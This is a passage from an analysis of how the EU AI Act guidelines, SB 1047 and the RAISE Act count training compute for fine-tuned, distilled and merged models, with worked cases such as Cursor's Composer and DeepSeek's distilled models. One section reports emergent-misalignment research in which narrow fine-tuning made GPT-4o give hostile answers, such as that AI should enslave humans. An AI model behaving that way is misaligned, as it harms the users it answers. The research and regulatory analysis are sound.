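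All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision. Cursor trained Composer 2 partly with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, which chips process faster than 16-bit ones. A company that trains this way and uses the hardware formula will undercount unless it enters the higher peak speed for those formats.

Estimates based on architecture and on hardware usage can agree closely. For a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the EU AI Office calculated 2.0 × 10^22 FLOP from the architecture and 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP from hardware usage. A modifier will often need both methods, because it has usage records for its own training but may know only the parameter and token counts of the original model.

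### The 30% margin

Providers may use any method to estimate compute if, in their best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must document their assumptions. The April draft presumed approximations valid only if they changed the result by less than 5%. The European Commission says the margin is now wider because precise estimates are difficult to make, for instance before training has finished.

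Given the 30% margin of error, a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the systemic-risk threshold. The margin does not raise the threshold, so a provider whose best estimate is 1.1 × 10^25 still has to notify the Commission.

Errors matter more for the one-third criterion because it compares two estimates. Suppose a modifier estimates that it used 25% of the original model's compute. If one estimate is 30% too high and the other 30% too low, the true share is about 13% or 46%, depending on which is too high. Two acceptable estimates can therefore leave a modifier unsure whether its share is above or below one-third.

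### What goes into the total

The table shows how the Commission treats the main items when it calculates cumulative compute.

| Included | Left out |
| --- | --- |
| Training that changes the model's own weights | Training the teacher in distillation |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any existing weights that the developer merged or started from | Training reward models and other auxiliary models |
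| | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |
| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

Under the last entry in the left column, the original developer's compute counts toward the total for the model with the 31% modification described earlier. That model is therefore above 10^25, but it remains unclear whether anyone has to notify the Commission.

The compute used to generate discarded samples counts because the developer had to generate them to find the good ones. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. But if a data-generation experiment fails and the developer discards all the results, it counts none of that compute. The distinction makes sense because none of the failed experiment's data reached the model, but it gives a developer near the threshold a reason to describe its worst batches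 as failed experiments.

Compute used to generate public synthetic data is exempt because developers may be unable to tell that data apart from other public text. A developer just above 10^25 FLOP could therefore publish its synthetic data and apparently subtract the compute used to generate it, even though the model would be no less capable. Few developers would want to give rivals that data, though, and publication would let outsiders examine it.

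The two definitions may treat reinforcement learning differently. The model makes many attempts at a task, and the developer uses the scored attempts to adjust the weights. The compute used to generate private attempts counts toward the cumulative total as synthetic data generation, but it is unclear whether it contributes "directly" to parameter updates. If generating an attempt takes two operations per parameter for each token and training on it takes six, leaving out generation removes a quarter of the compute, or more if the developer discards many attempts.

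### A worked distillation

Suppose a developer trains a student model with 20 billion parameters from random weights on 2 trillion tokens, all generated by a teacher model. The teacher is a dense model with 200 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The developer keeps all the generated text and does not publish it. For simplicity, the calculation leaves out the compute used to process the prompts.

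| Item | Calculation | FLOP | In the student's cumulative total? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training the student | 6 × (20 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) | 2.4 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Generating the text | 2 × (200 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) | 8 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Training the teacher | 6 × (200 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) | 1.8 × 10^25 | No |

The student's total is 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of the systemic-risk threshold. This excludes the teacher's training, which took 75 times as much compute as the student's training. Including it would bring the total to 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. On the narrow definition, the student's training compute is 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, still enough to suggest that the student is a general-purpose model.

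Generating the text takes more than three times as much compute as training the student, so the number of discarded samples can determine whether the student exceeds the threshold. If the developer keeps only one sample in 13, generation takes 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts the student over the threshold. If the developer then publishes the whole dataset, the counted total falls to 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, even though the student's weights are the same.

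The developer may also have to estimate the teacher's share with little information about the teacher. A company that buys text from another company's closed model usually can't see how many parameters the model has, and a company that buys a finished dataset may not know how many samples the seller rejected. The EU AI Office recognised this problem in April 2025 and proposed accepting reasonable, documented estimates. The final text has no special rule for these cases, only the general 30% margin.

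Sometimes the student is trained to match the teacher's predictions on existing text, rather than on text the teacher generated. The teacher must still run a forward pass for each token, which takes about the same compute, 2 × P × D. The Commission does not list this case, but those passes probably count under its general rule because they contribute to the student's capabilities.

If the developer instead builds the student from part of the teacher's weights, the teacher's 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP would count toward the student's total, because the Commission includes the training behind any weights a model is built from. The student would therefore be above the threshold from the start.

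There is a reasonable case for otherwise leaving out the teacher's training. One teacher can train hundreds of students, and counting its training would put every student of a very large model over the threshold, even a tiny one that only summarises emails. But the rule also leaves out much of what makes a good student capable, which is the problem New York's deleted distillation clause addressed.

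### A worked merger

The Commission's rule has the opposite effect for merged models. Suppose two companies separately train dense models with 70 billion parameters on about 14.3 trillion tokens each. Training each model takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the systemic-risk threshold. If someone then averages the two models' weights, the merged model's cumulative compute is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the AI Act presumes that it has high-impact capabilities.

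Averaging the two models' weights takes one addition and one multiplication for each pair of weights, or about 1.4 × 10^11 operations in total. That is less than a trillionth of the compute used to train either model.

If one developer trained and merged both models, it must notify the Commission. The position is less clear if a third company merged them, because its own training compute is practically zero and so it would not be the provider under the one-third criterion. This is the same gap as in the 31% modification, but it can arise with smaller models. Fine-tuning creates the gap only when the original model used more than 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, while a merger can pass 10^25 with two models just above 5 × 10^24, or four just above 2.5 × 10^24.

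The Commission could close this gap by treating one model as the original and the other's training as part of the modification. The modification's compute would then equal 100% of the original's, and the company that merged the models would be the provider. The rule on merged weights partly supports this reading, but it concerns the total for the finished model, not the size of a modification.

The model produced by such a merger may also be less capable than the presumption implies. Separately trained networks usually organise what they learn differently, so simply averaging their weights often works badly. The company could test the merged model and argue that it falls short of the most advanced models. Merging tends to work better when the models are fine-tuned versions of the same base, but then it is less clear how to count the compute.

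### Does a shared base count once or twice?

Suppose a base model is trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Two companies each fine-tune a copy with another 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and a third merges the two versions by averaging their weights. If the base model's compute is counted once, the total is 7 × 10^24 FLOP. If it is counted once for each version, the total is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the merged model passes the threshold.

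For merged models, the Commission's only instruction is to include the compute used to train the combined weights. When a developer merges two versions of the same base model, the better reading is that the base model's compute counts once, because the Act refers to the computation used for a model's training and the developer trained the base model only once. The instruction could also mean adding the two versions' totals, which would count the base model's compute twice.

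Counting shared compute more than once would also give absurd totals for weight averaging within a single training run, which the Commission covers in the same rule. Developers sometimes save several checkpoints near the end of a run and average them. If a run took 2 × 10^24 FLOP and the developer averaged its last ten checkpoints, adding up the compute used to reach each one would give nearly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, although the averaging took almost no extra computation.

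Counting a shared base model's compute only once requires knowing where each merged model came from. Cursor's launch post for Composer 2 did not mention its base model, Kimi, and a company that merged two models with undisclosed bases might not realise that the bases were the same.

### Four real releases

The table shows how four models would be treated under the EU guidelines, the final text of SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as signed in December 2025. It assumes that each model is on the EU market and ignores when the rules took effect. The compute figures are estimates.

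| Model | Total compute (FLOP) | EU guidelines | SB 1047 | Original RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.9 × 10^24 | Probably the same model as Kimi K2, and below 10^25 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Composer 2 | 2.4 × 10^25, including 1.8 × 10^25 by Cursor | Cursor is the provider, and the total is above 10^25 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Composer 2.5 | 3.9 × 10^25, including 3.3 × 10^25 by Cursor | As for Composer 2 | Not covered | Not covered |
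| DeepSeek's 70B distilled model | 6.3 × 10^24, including 10^22 by DeepSeek | DeepSeek is well below one-third | Not covered | Not covered |

The estimate for Kimi K2.5 uses token counts from Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026). Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15 trillion tokens of text. It then continued training on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images, and roughly 0.7 trillion more in a later stage with longer inputs. With 32 billion active parameters, that gives 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (30.7 × 10^12), or about 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP. This leaves out reinforcement learning, private synthetic data, the separate training of the part that processes images, and the extra arithmetic that long inputs require. Those items would have to add about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP for Kimi K2.5 to reach the 10^25 threshold, so it is probably below it, but the published figures don't prove this.

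Moonshot's update, Kimi K2.5, used slightly more compute than the original Kimi K2. Under the lifecycle rule, K2.5 would still be the same model because the new training started from K2. The Commission's wording leaves some doubt, since Moonshot calls the second stage "joint pre-training" and that stage used as much data as the first. If it counts as another large pre-training run, K2.5 is a new model.

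Moonshot's compliance deadline could depend on whether K2.5 counts as a new model. *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) described the earlier model on 28 July 2025, five days before the cut-off for the grace period. If K2 was on the EU market by the cut-off and K2.5 is the same model, Moonshot has until August 2027 to comply for both. If K2.5 is new, Moonshot's duties for it began on release.

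### Composer 2 and Composer 2.5

The one-quarter figure for the base model's share of Composer 2's compute comes from a post by Lee Robinson of Cursor, which Dataconomy reproduced. If the base model took 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the total is about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, of which Cursor contributed about 1.8 × 10^25.

Robinson may have meant only the K2.5 stage, not the earlier training of K2. The K2.5 stage took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so Cursor's training would have used about 9 × 10^24 and the total, including K2, would be about 1.5 × 10^25. Cursor's compute would still be well above a third of Kimi's, and the model's total would still be above 10^25. The breakdown is clearer for Composer 2.5, because a chart on Cursor's *Composer* page shows Kimi K2, Kimi K2.5 and Cursor's own training separately. The 85% that Cursor claims for itself therefore appears to exclude both Kimi stages.

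A second uncertainty is how much of Cursor's compute went into generating attempts for reinforcement learning. According to Cursor's technical report, separate clusters in the United States and Europe generated the attempts while the training cluster updated the weights. If the narrow definition excludes generation, Cursor's share shrinks. But on the main estimate, Cursor would fall below a third of Kimi's compute only if less than about 11% of its compute went into updating weights. With two operations to generate and six to train, that figure would be 75% if Cursor trained on every attempt, so it would have had to discard a great many attempts to fall below 11%.

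On these figures, Cursor would have systemic-risk duties for Composer 2 even though Moonshot probably had none for Kimi. Cursor could try to rebut the presumption by arguing that Composer is only a coding model. In April 2025 the EU AI Office gave a model trained only on code as an example of one that might be too narrow to count as general-purpose. The Commission left this example out of the final guidelines, in which "text" includes code. Composer 2 also started from a general model and can answer questions and write plans.

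Cursor would also find it hard to argue that Composer 2 was far from the frontier at its release. On Cursor's own coding benchmark in March 2026, Composer 2 scored 61.3, compared with 63.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 36.0 for Kimi K2.5. Cursor would have a better case if it could show that Composer 2 lagged well behind in other fields, such as biology.

The American tests give a different answer because they start at 10^26 operations. Composer 2.5 would have fallen outside SB 1047's fine-tuning test, which applied only to fine-tuning a covered model, because the original model, Kimi K2.5, was far too small to be one. Cursor's own training was large enough to meet the test's other requirements. It took about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, more than the threshold of 3 × 10^25, and would have cost about $23 million at the rough 2024 price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, more than the $10 million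 minimum. The RAISE Act's distillation clause would not have applied either, since neither Kimi nor Composer was a frontier model.

Cursor's next model should be easier to classify because it will use ten times the total compute and will not be built on another developer's model. If that means ten times the compute of Composer 2.5, it will take about 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above every compute threshold in the three tests. At the same 2024 price, it would cost about $270 million, well over the $100 million minimum in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act.

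### DeepSeek's distilled models

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason through problems, along with several smaller models distilled from it. DeepSeek made the smaller models by fine-tuning existing open models from the Llama and Qwen families on about 800,000 samples prepared with R1. In law, each smaller model is therefore also a modified version of another company's model.

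The largest student started from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which Meta had trained on about 15 trillion tokens, using roughly 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. On the generous assumptions that each sample contained 10,000 tokens and that DeepSeek went through the data three times, the fine-tuning would have used 24 billion tokens and about 10^22 FLOP, or 0.16% of the original compute. By the one-third criterion, DeepSeek would not be the student's provider.

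R1's own training does not count toward the student's total, and generating the samples adds little. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so writing 8 billion tokens would take about 6 × 10^20 FLOP. Even if DeepSeek had discarded 99 samples for every one it kept, generating them all would have taken only 6 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1% of the compute used to train the Llama model.

The original RAISE Act's distillation clause would not have covered the student either, because R1 was not a frontier model. Training R1's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold. Fine-tuning the student would also have cost about $7,000 at the 2024 price, well below the clause's $5 million threshold.

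## Does the compute spent on a modification predict how much the model changes?

Every compute threshold for modified models is based on the assumption that more training on top of a model changes it more. The one-third criterion and SB 1047's figure of 3 × 10^25 operations are also based on the assumption that changes made with less compute are usually small enough to leave responsibility with the original developer. The first assumption holds fairly well when a developer runs the same kind of training for longer, but there are well-documented counterexamples to the second.

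### Large changes from little training

Doubts about compute as a predictor of change predate the EU guidelines. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues surveyed ways to improve a finished model. They estimated that most of these techniques raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The survey also covered prompts and tools, and the models it studied are long out of date. Researchers have since measured the effects of small training runs more directly, especially runs that teach a model to reason at length before answering.

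In early 2025, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from a Google model (*s1*). The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 27% to 50%. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 1.2 × 10^19 operations assuming 50% utilisation. Training the original model on 18 trillion tokens took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, so the one-third threshold would be nearly 100,000 times the compute used for fine-tuning.

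The same researchers also varied the data, and in this experiment the choice of examples mattered more than the amount of training. Training on 1,000 questions picked at random from their pool of 59,000 gave a score of only 37%, compared with 50% for the original 1,000. Training on all 59,000 took 56 times as many chip-hours and gave 53%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gap between 50% and 53% is a single problem.

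DeepSeek's report on R1 compares two ways of training another version of the same Qwen model. Large-scale reinforcement learning, over more than 10,000 steps, brought the model to 47% on the 2024 AIME. Distillation, in this case fine-tuning on the 800,000 samples prepared with R1, brought it to 73%. DeepSeek concluded that reinforcement learning on a small model can take enormous computing power and still do worse than distillation. The compute used to train the small model itself is therefore a poor predictor of the result.

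The reasoning phase added little compute to commercial models in 2025. According to The Decoder, Nvidia used about 10^23 FLOP for the reasoning phase of Llama-Nemotron Ultra, and Microsoft used less than 10^20 for Phi-4-reasoning. Nvidia's model is derived from a Llama model that Meta trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the reasoning phase added roughly 0.3%.

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves without teaching it a useful skill. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model almost never did. The effect disappeared when the training examples contained the same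 insecure code but the user requested it for a security class. The two training runs used nearly the same compute and differed mainly in the apparent reason for writing the code.

At 1,000 tokens each, which is a high estimate, 6,000 examples come to 6 million tokens. If GPT-4o was trained on as many tokens as the 13 trillion reported for GPT-4, the examples amount to less than a millionth of its original training data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the effect with even lighter training. They trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. The effect appeared in a model with half a billion parameters, and in a larger one when they trained only a single, very small low-rank adapter.

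These experiments use questions chosen to elicit bad answers, so the percentages don't describe everyday use. It is also debatable whether a model that answers normally 80% of the time has changed "significantly" in the Commission's sense. But if the original developer had tested the model for hostile behaviour and found almost none, those results would no longer describe the modified version. Williams and colleagues note that light fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards.

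### Were the abilities already there?

A defender of compute thresholds can reply that light training mostly brings out abilities the model already had. On this view, the original developer's compute created those abilities, and the modifier only made them easier to use.

Several experiments support this. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a small Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning. The training raised the share of correct answers on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the original model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's choice of token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the original model begin with "Alright", as the trained one always did, recovered 35% of the gain with no change to its weights.

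The substitutions nearly doubled the length of the average answer, from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, because each borrowed word altered what the untrained model wrote next. A few decisions can therefore change a model's behaviour a great deal, even if the model already had most of the skills to carry them out.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a more direct test of whether a model could already produce the right answers before reinforcement learning. The researchers took 29 school mathematics problems that the model got wrong before this training and right afterwards. They gave the original model 64 attempts at each problem, and it solved all 29 at least once. Short training mainly taught the model to format and organise its answers, while longer training also modestly improved its reasoning.

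The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cites work in which weak or random rewards significantly improved models' mathematical reasoning. The models can't have learned much mathematics from random rewards, so the training probably made them use methods they already had.

Others think reinforcement learning can add abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can master simple steps and combine them into solutions it could not previously produce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that standard methods often fail to do this because, if every attempt at a problem is wrong, there is no successful attempt to reinforce. It proposes ordering the training problems in a curriculum. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a rough consensus that training sharpens what a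 model already does well and may add something new near the edge of its competence.

The distinction between drawing out an ability and creating one matters most in law when deciding what the original developer could have foreseen. If a dangerous ability shows up once in 64 attempts, a developer that tests thoroughly can find it before release. This is a good reason for the original developer to keep some responsibility when the modification is light.

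It is a weaker reason to treat the modified model as unchanged. In the test with 29 problems, the original model was right on about 24% of single attempts, and the researchers could recognise the right answers because they had the solutions. Someone following a model's instructions for a laboratory procedure may have no way to check them. For that person, a reliably correct model is much more useful, and potentially more dangerous, than one that is right a quarter of the time. The argument also applies poorly to emergent misalignment. The original GPT-4o may have been capable of writing hostile answers, but its developer could hardly have tested every narrow dataset that might bring them out.

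### What large reinforcement-learning runs add

The best evidence for compute thresholds comes from much larger modifications. Cursor's two Composer models started from the same checkpoint of Kimi K2.5, and the second received considerably more training. The table gives their scores on two public coding benchmarks, with Moonshot's own results for Kimi in brackets.

| Model | Cursor's compute relative to its base | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Multilingual |
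| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.5 | None | 47.3 (50.8) | 65.1 (73.0) |
| Composer 2 | About 3 times | 61.7 | 73.7 |
| Composer 2.5 | About 5.7 times | 69.3 | 79.8 |

Scores on both tests rose with more training, which is consistent with the assumption behind a compute threshold. Cursor also found that Composer 2 improved both its average score and its best score across several attempts. If training had only made the model more consistent, the best score should have barely changed. Cursor therefore concluded that reinforcement learning had widened the range of problems the model could solve.

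The size of the change is harder to measure. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 beats Kimi by 8.6 points when Cursor runs both models, but by only 0.7 points when Kimi's score is the one Moonshot reported. The gap is 25 points on Cursor's own benchmark. As expected, the gain is largest there, because Cursor trained Composer for the kind of work that benchmark contains. None of these tests would show a change in other areas, such as the model's knowledge of biology.

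A more controlled experiment used chess. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained models of up to a billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on reasoning written as chess moves, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. They tried 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning. Within the range they studied, each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised the score by about the same amount:

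score = reference score + B × log10(compute / reference compute)

B is the gain from a tenfold increase in compute. If modifications followed this pattern, going from 3% to 30% of the original compute would add as much as going from 0.3% to 3%. Much of the change could therefore come well before one-third of the original compute, and there would be no jump at that point.

B also depended on the original model. Models with more pre-training gained more from the same increase in reinforcement learning, and Shen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics. These results count against letting the threshold rise with the amount of original training data, as the Commission's does, because heavily trained models improved faster in these experiments and were not harder to change.

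On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened good moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent, but it also reinforced wrong ones. These small chess models are very different from commercial systems, but the result is consistent with the view that extensive training can do more than refine existing abilities.

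The same total compute can also produce different amounts of learning. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides reinforcement-learning compute into generating attempts, updating the model and scoring the results. A larger model uses more compute per token, so a fixed amount of compute allows fewer attempts or updates. The type of task matters too. In Microsoft data included in Lambert's (2026) talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, the median attempt at a software engineering task took 93 minutes and 249 turns, compared with seven minutes and one turn for mathematics and science. Training on long tasks probably uses far more compute for each scored attempt.

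### How much training now comes after pre-training

When the Commission drafted its guidelines, few modifications used close to a third of the original model's training compute. The Decoder's 2025 report put typical reasoning training at 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP, while the largest complete training runs exceeded 10^26. Reasoning training of that size would have used at most about 1% of the compute of such a run.

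Post-training has since taken a much larger share of compute. Lambert reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI together use their computing power. In that estimate, pre-training falls from 67% of the total in the first quarter of 2024 to 7% in the last quarter of 2026, while reinforcement learning and other post-training rise from 5% to 55%. The later quarters are projections.

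These shares cover whole companies, so they include experiments and several models. They also can't be read directly as shares of FLOP, because chips do less useful arithmetic per hour in reinforcement learning than in pre-training. Epoch AI, a research organisation, assumes that training runs achieve 15–35% of a chip's peak speed in pre-training and 5–20% in reinforcement learning. If the SemiAnalysis shares measure chip time, post-training gets almost eight times as much as pre-training. Even if all post-training ran at 5% of peak speed and pre-training ran at 35%, post-training would still involve slightly more operations.

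Cursor's figure of 85% for its share of Composer 2.5 is still the clearest for a single model. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base as GPT-4o, and that post-training alone drove its models' gains for 18 months. If so, the Commission's lifecycle rule would treat all of them as one model. A newer flagship model does not always take more training compute than an older one. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less than the earlier GPT-4.5.

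The growth of post-training has two opposite effects on whether companies that modify other people's models cross the one-third line. It makes crossing it more likely, because a serious reinforcement-learning project can now use more compute than the pre-training did.

But post-training by the original developer also raises the threshold. Suppose a developer uses 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and little for anything else. The threshold for a modifier, one-third of the original training compute, is then about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer adds 4 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning before release, the threshold rises to about 1.7 × 10^25. A modifier could then use more compute than the pre-training run did and stay below the threshold. The exact figure would depend on how much of the compute used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning counts as training compute.

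Distillation may leave some of this compute uncounted. Lambert describes a recipe that spread in 2026, in which a developer trains several specialist models with reinforcement learning and then distils them into a single student model. Examples include DeepSeek V4 and recent GPT models. The Commission's rules do not count the compute used to train a teacher model towards its student. A company that modified an open model this way could therefore use most of its compute on the specialists and report only a small amount for the model it releases.

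### Missed changes and false alarms

A compute threshold can miss a large change or catch a trivial one, and the published evidence contains many more examples of the first. Nvidia's reasoning phase used less than a hundredth of the compute needed to reach the one-third threshold, and the *s1* training used about a hundred-thousandth. The emergent misalignment experiments used even less compute relative to the original training. A threshold of a tenth, or even 1%, would also have missed all of them.

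The evidence suggests that when a modification greatly changes a model, it often uses far less compute than the one-third threshold. It doesn't show that most modifications below the threshold are important, because researchers tend to publish surprising results and nobody appears to have surveyed a representative sample of fine-tuned models. Many modifications presumably adjust a model's tone or teach it a company's terminology.

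False alarms seem rare so far, at least for large models. Composer 2 looks like one only on SWE-bench Multilingual, and only if Moonshot's figure for Kimi is used. Cost helps explain this. At rough 2024 compute prices, a third of Kimi K2.5's estimated compute would cost about $1.4 million, and few companies would spend that and then release a model that was hardly different. For a model trained with 10^23 FLOP, a third would cost only about $23,000, which a company could easily spend on a narrow product that barely differs from the original in most respects.

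Some modifications that exceed the compute threshold but barely change the model may also go unnoticed, because companies rarely publish training runs that achieved little. Very few modifiers have exceeded the threshold, so the low number of known cases is weak evidence of how often this would happen if many more modifiers exceeded it.

The errors also have different consequences. A false alarm means some extra paperwork or, if the model has systemic risk, expensive testing that finds nothing new. A missed change can leave a model in use with an outdated risk assessment.

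### Why regulators still use compute

Regulators reply that compute is known in advance and easy to check. A company budgets for chips before training and has invoices and usage records afterwards. California must weigh both qualities in its annual review of SB 53's definitions. Pacchiardi and colleagues, who prefer to measure behaviour, accept that proxies such as compute are generally faster and cheaper than extensive testing.

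The reply is strongest for large training runs. A company about to spend several times the original model's compute can expect a substantial change and can prepare its documentation before training ends. The reply is a much weaker reason for leaving out small runs, because a company can know that it will use 0.001% of the original compute and still not know how the model will behave afterwards.

Developers can't test how much a modification changes a model before training, because the modified model doesn't exist yet. Pacchiardi and colleagues considered whether developers could instead calculate a limit on how far a given amount of fine-tuning would change a model, but they knew of no technique for this and doubted that one would appear soon. So if companies need an answer before they train, regulators have to rely on facts about the training itself, and compute is the easiest of these to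 measure.

Regulators could also use other facts about a modification. Pacchiardi and colleagues list its cost, the amount and variety of its data, and the number of parameters changed. They also point out that adding skills to a model is much harder than removing them, so a threshold suited to training that improves a model's programming would be far too high for training that makes it forget something. They propose experiments that would vary the amount of modification under popular methods, such as low-rank adaptation and distillation, and measure the resulting change in capabilities. If the relationship were predictable, regulators could set a separate threshold for each method.

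This would be better than using one ratio for every kind of training, but it would still leave large errors when the choice of examples matters more than their number, as in the *s1* experiments.

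## Could a test measure the change in behaviour instead?

A compute threshold depends on a guess about how much a given amount of training changes a model. Regulators could instead test the model before and after a modification and compare the results. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two ways to do this in their framework for the JRC. One compares how capable the two models are in a few broad areas, and the other compares their answers to individual questions.

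The framework has no legal force. The Joint Research Centre (2025) published it in October 2025 with five other outside studies, about three months after the Commission settled on the one-third criterion. The JRC expected the studies to inform later work on the AI Act.

### Comparing capability profiles

A capability profile is a short list of numbers, one for each broad ability. The framework's profile comes from a companion report by Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, which was meant to determine which models count as general-purpose. A summary, *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, lists four areas: attention and scanning, comprehension and expression, conceptualisation and learning, and quantitative and logical reasoning. Testers rate the difficulty of each question, and a model's level in an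 area depends on how often it succeeds at each degree of difficulty.

Call the original model's levels C_o and the altered model's levels C_a. The L1 distance adds up the differences in all n areas, ignoring whether each is a gain or a loss:

L1 = |C_o,1 − C_a,1| + |C_o,2 − C_a,2| + … + |C_o,n − C_a,n|

The L-infinity distance is the largest single difference:

L-infinity = the maximum of |C_o,i − C_a,i| over all n areas

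Suppose a company modifies a model twice. The levels in this table are invented.

| Version | Attention | Comprehension | Conceptualisation | Quantitative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| After the first modification | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| After the second modification | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

By the L1 measure, the first modification moves the model by 0.8 and the second by 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The final version is 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 from the original, which is the sum of the two steps. By the L-infinity measure, the steps are 0.8 and 0.5, but the final version is only 1.0 from the original. If the law set the threshold at an L1 distance of 1, neither step alone would produce a new model, but the two together would.

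Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer L1 because it counts changes in every area and successive steps add up in this way. They add up only if no area moves one way and then the other. Suppose the second modification had instead cut the quantitative level from 3.3 to 2.7. The steps would be 0.8 and 0.6, which add up to 1.4, but the final version would be only 0.2 from the original. A regulator who added up the steps would call it a new model, while one who compared it directly with the original would see almost no change.

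Adding up the steps is mainly useful when nobody can test the original any more. It is then a cautious method, because the sum can be too high but never too low. This is also true of L-infinity, so the better argument for L1 is that it counts every area. The framework acknowledges that L-infinity is useful for checking that no single ability has jumped too far. A model that improves by 0.3 in all four areas has the same L1 distance as one that improves by 1.2 in a single area, though the second may worry a regulator more.

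Both distances treat losses the same as gains, so a heavily compressed model that lost 0.4 in every area would be 1.6 from the original and could count as new merely for being worse. A regulator concerned about danger could count only the gains, but gains are hard to see when a benchmark is saturated. If the original already answers nearly all the hardest questions in an area, the modified model's measured level can't be much higher, however much it has improved.

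### Comparing individual answers

Two models with identical profiles can still disagree about many questions. The framework's second method measures this with CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), a score that Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. It applies to multiple-choice questions:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

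The observed agreement is how often the models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. For each question, testers multiply the two models' probabilities for every option and add up the products, and then they average over all the questions. The expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach by chance. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option, and every question has k options, then:

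expected agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

A score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated ones would. The score must be adjusted for chance because two models that are both right 90% of the time will agree on most questions even if they have nothing in common.

Suppose a company makes two modified versions of a model and tests them and the original on 100 questions with four options each. All three get 80 right. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that each model assigns a probability of 100% to the option it chooses.

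| Questions | Version A and the original | Version B and the original |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 78 | 65 |
| Only the original right | 2 | 15 |
| Only the modified version right | 2 | 15 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 16 | 3 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 2 | 2 |
| Observed agreement | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| CAPA | 0.83 | 0.08 |

The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 0.653, for both versions. Version B is therefore hardly closer to the original than an unrelated model would be, though its accuracy is the same. If the questions it newly gets right were as hard as those it newly gets wrong, its capability profile would also be the same, and its L1 distance from the original would be zero.

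A small change in behaviour can also come with a large gain in capability. If a modified model gives the same answers as the original on 90 of 100 questions, but now gets the ten hardest right, its capability may have risen sharply.

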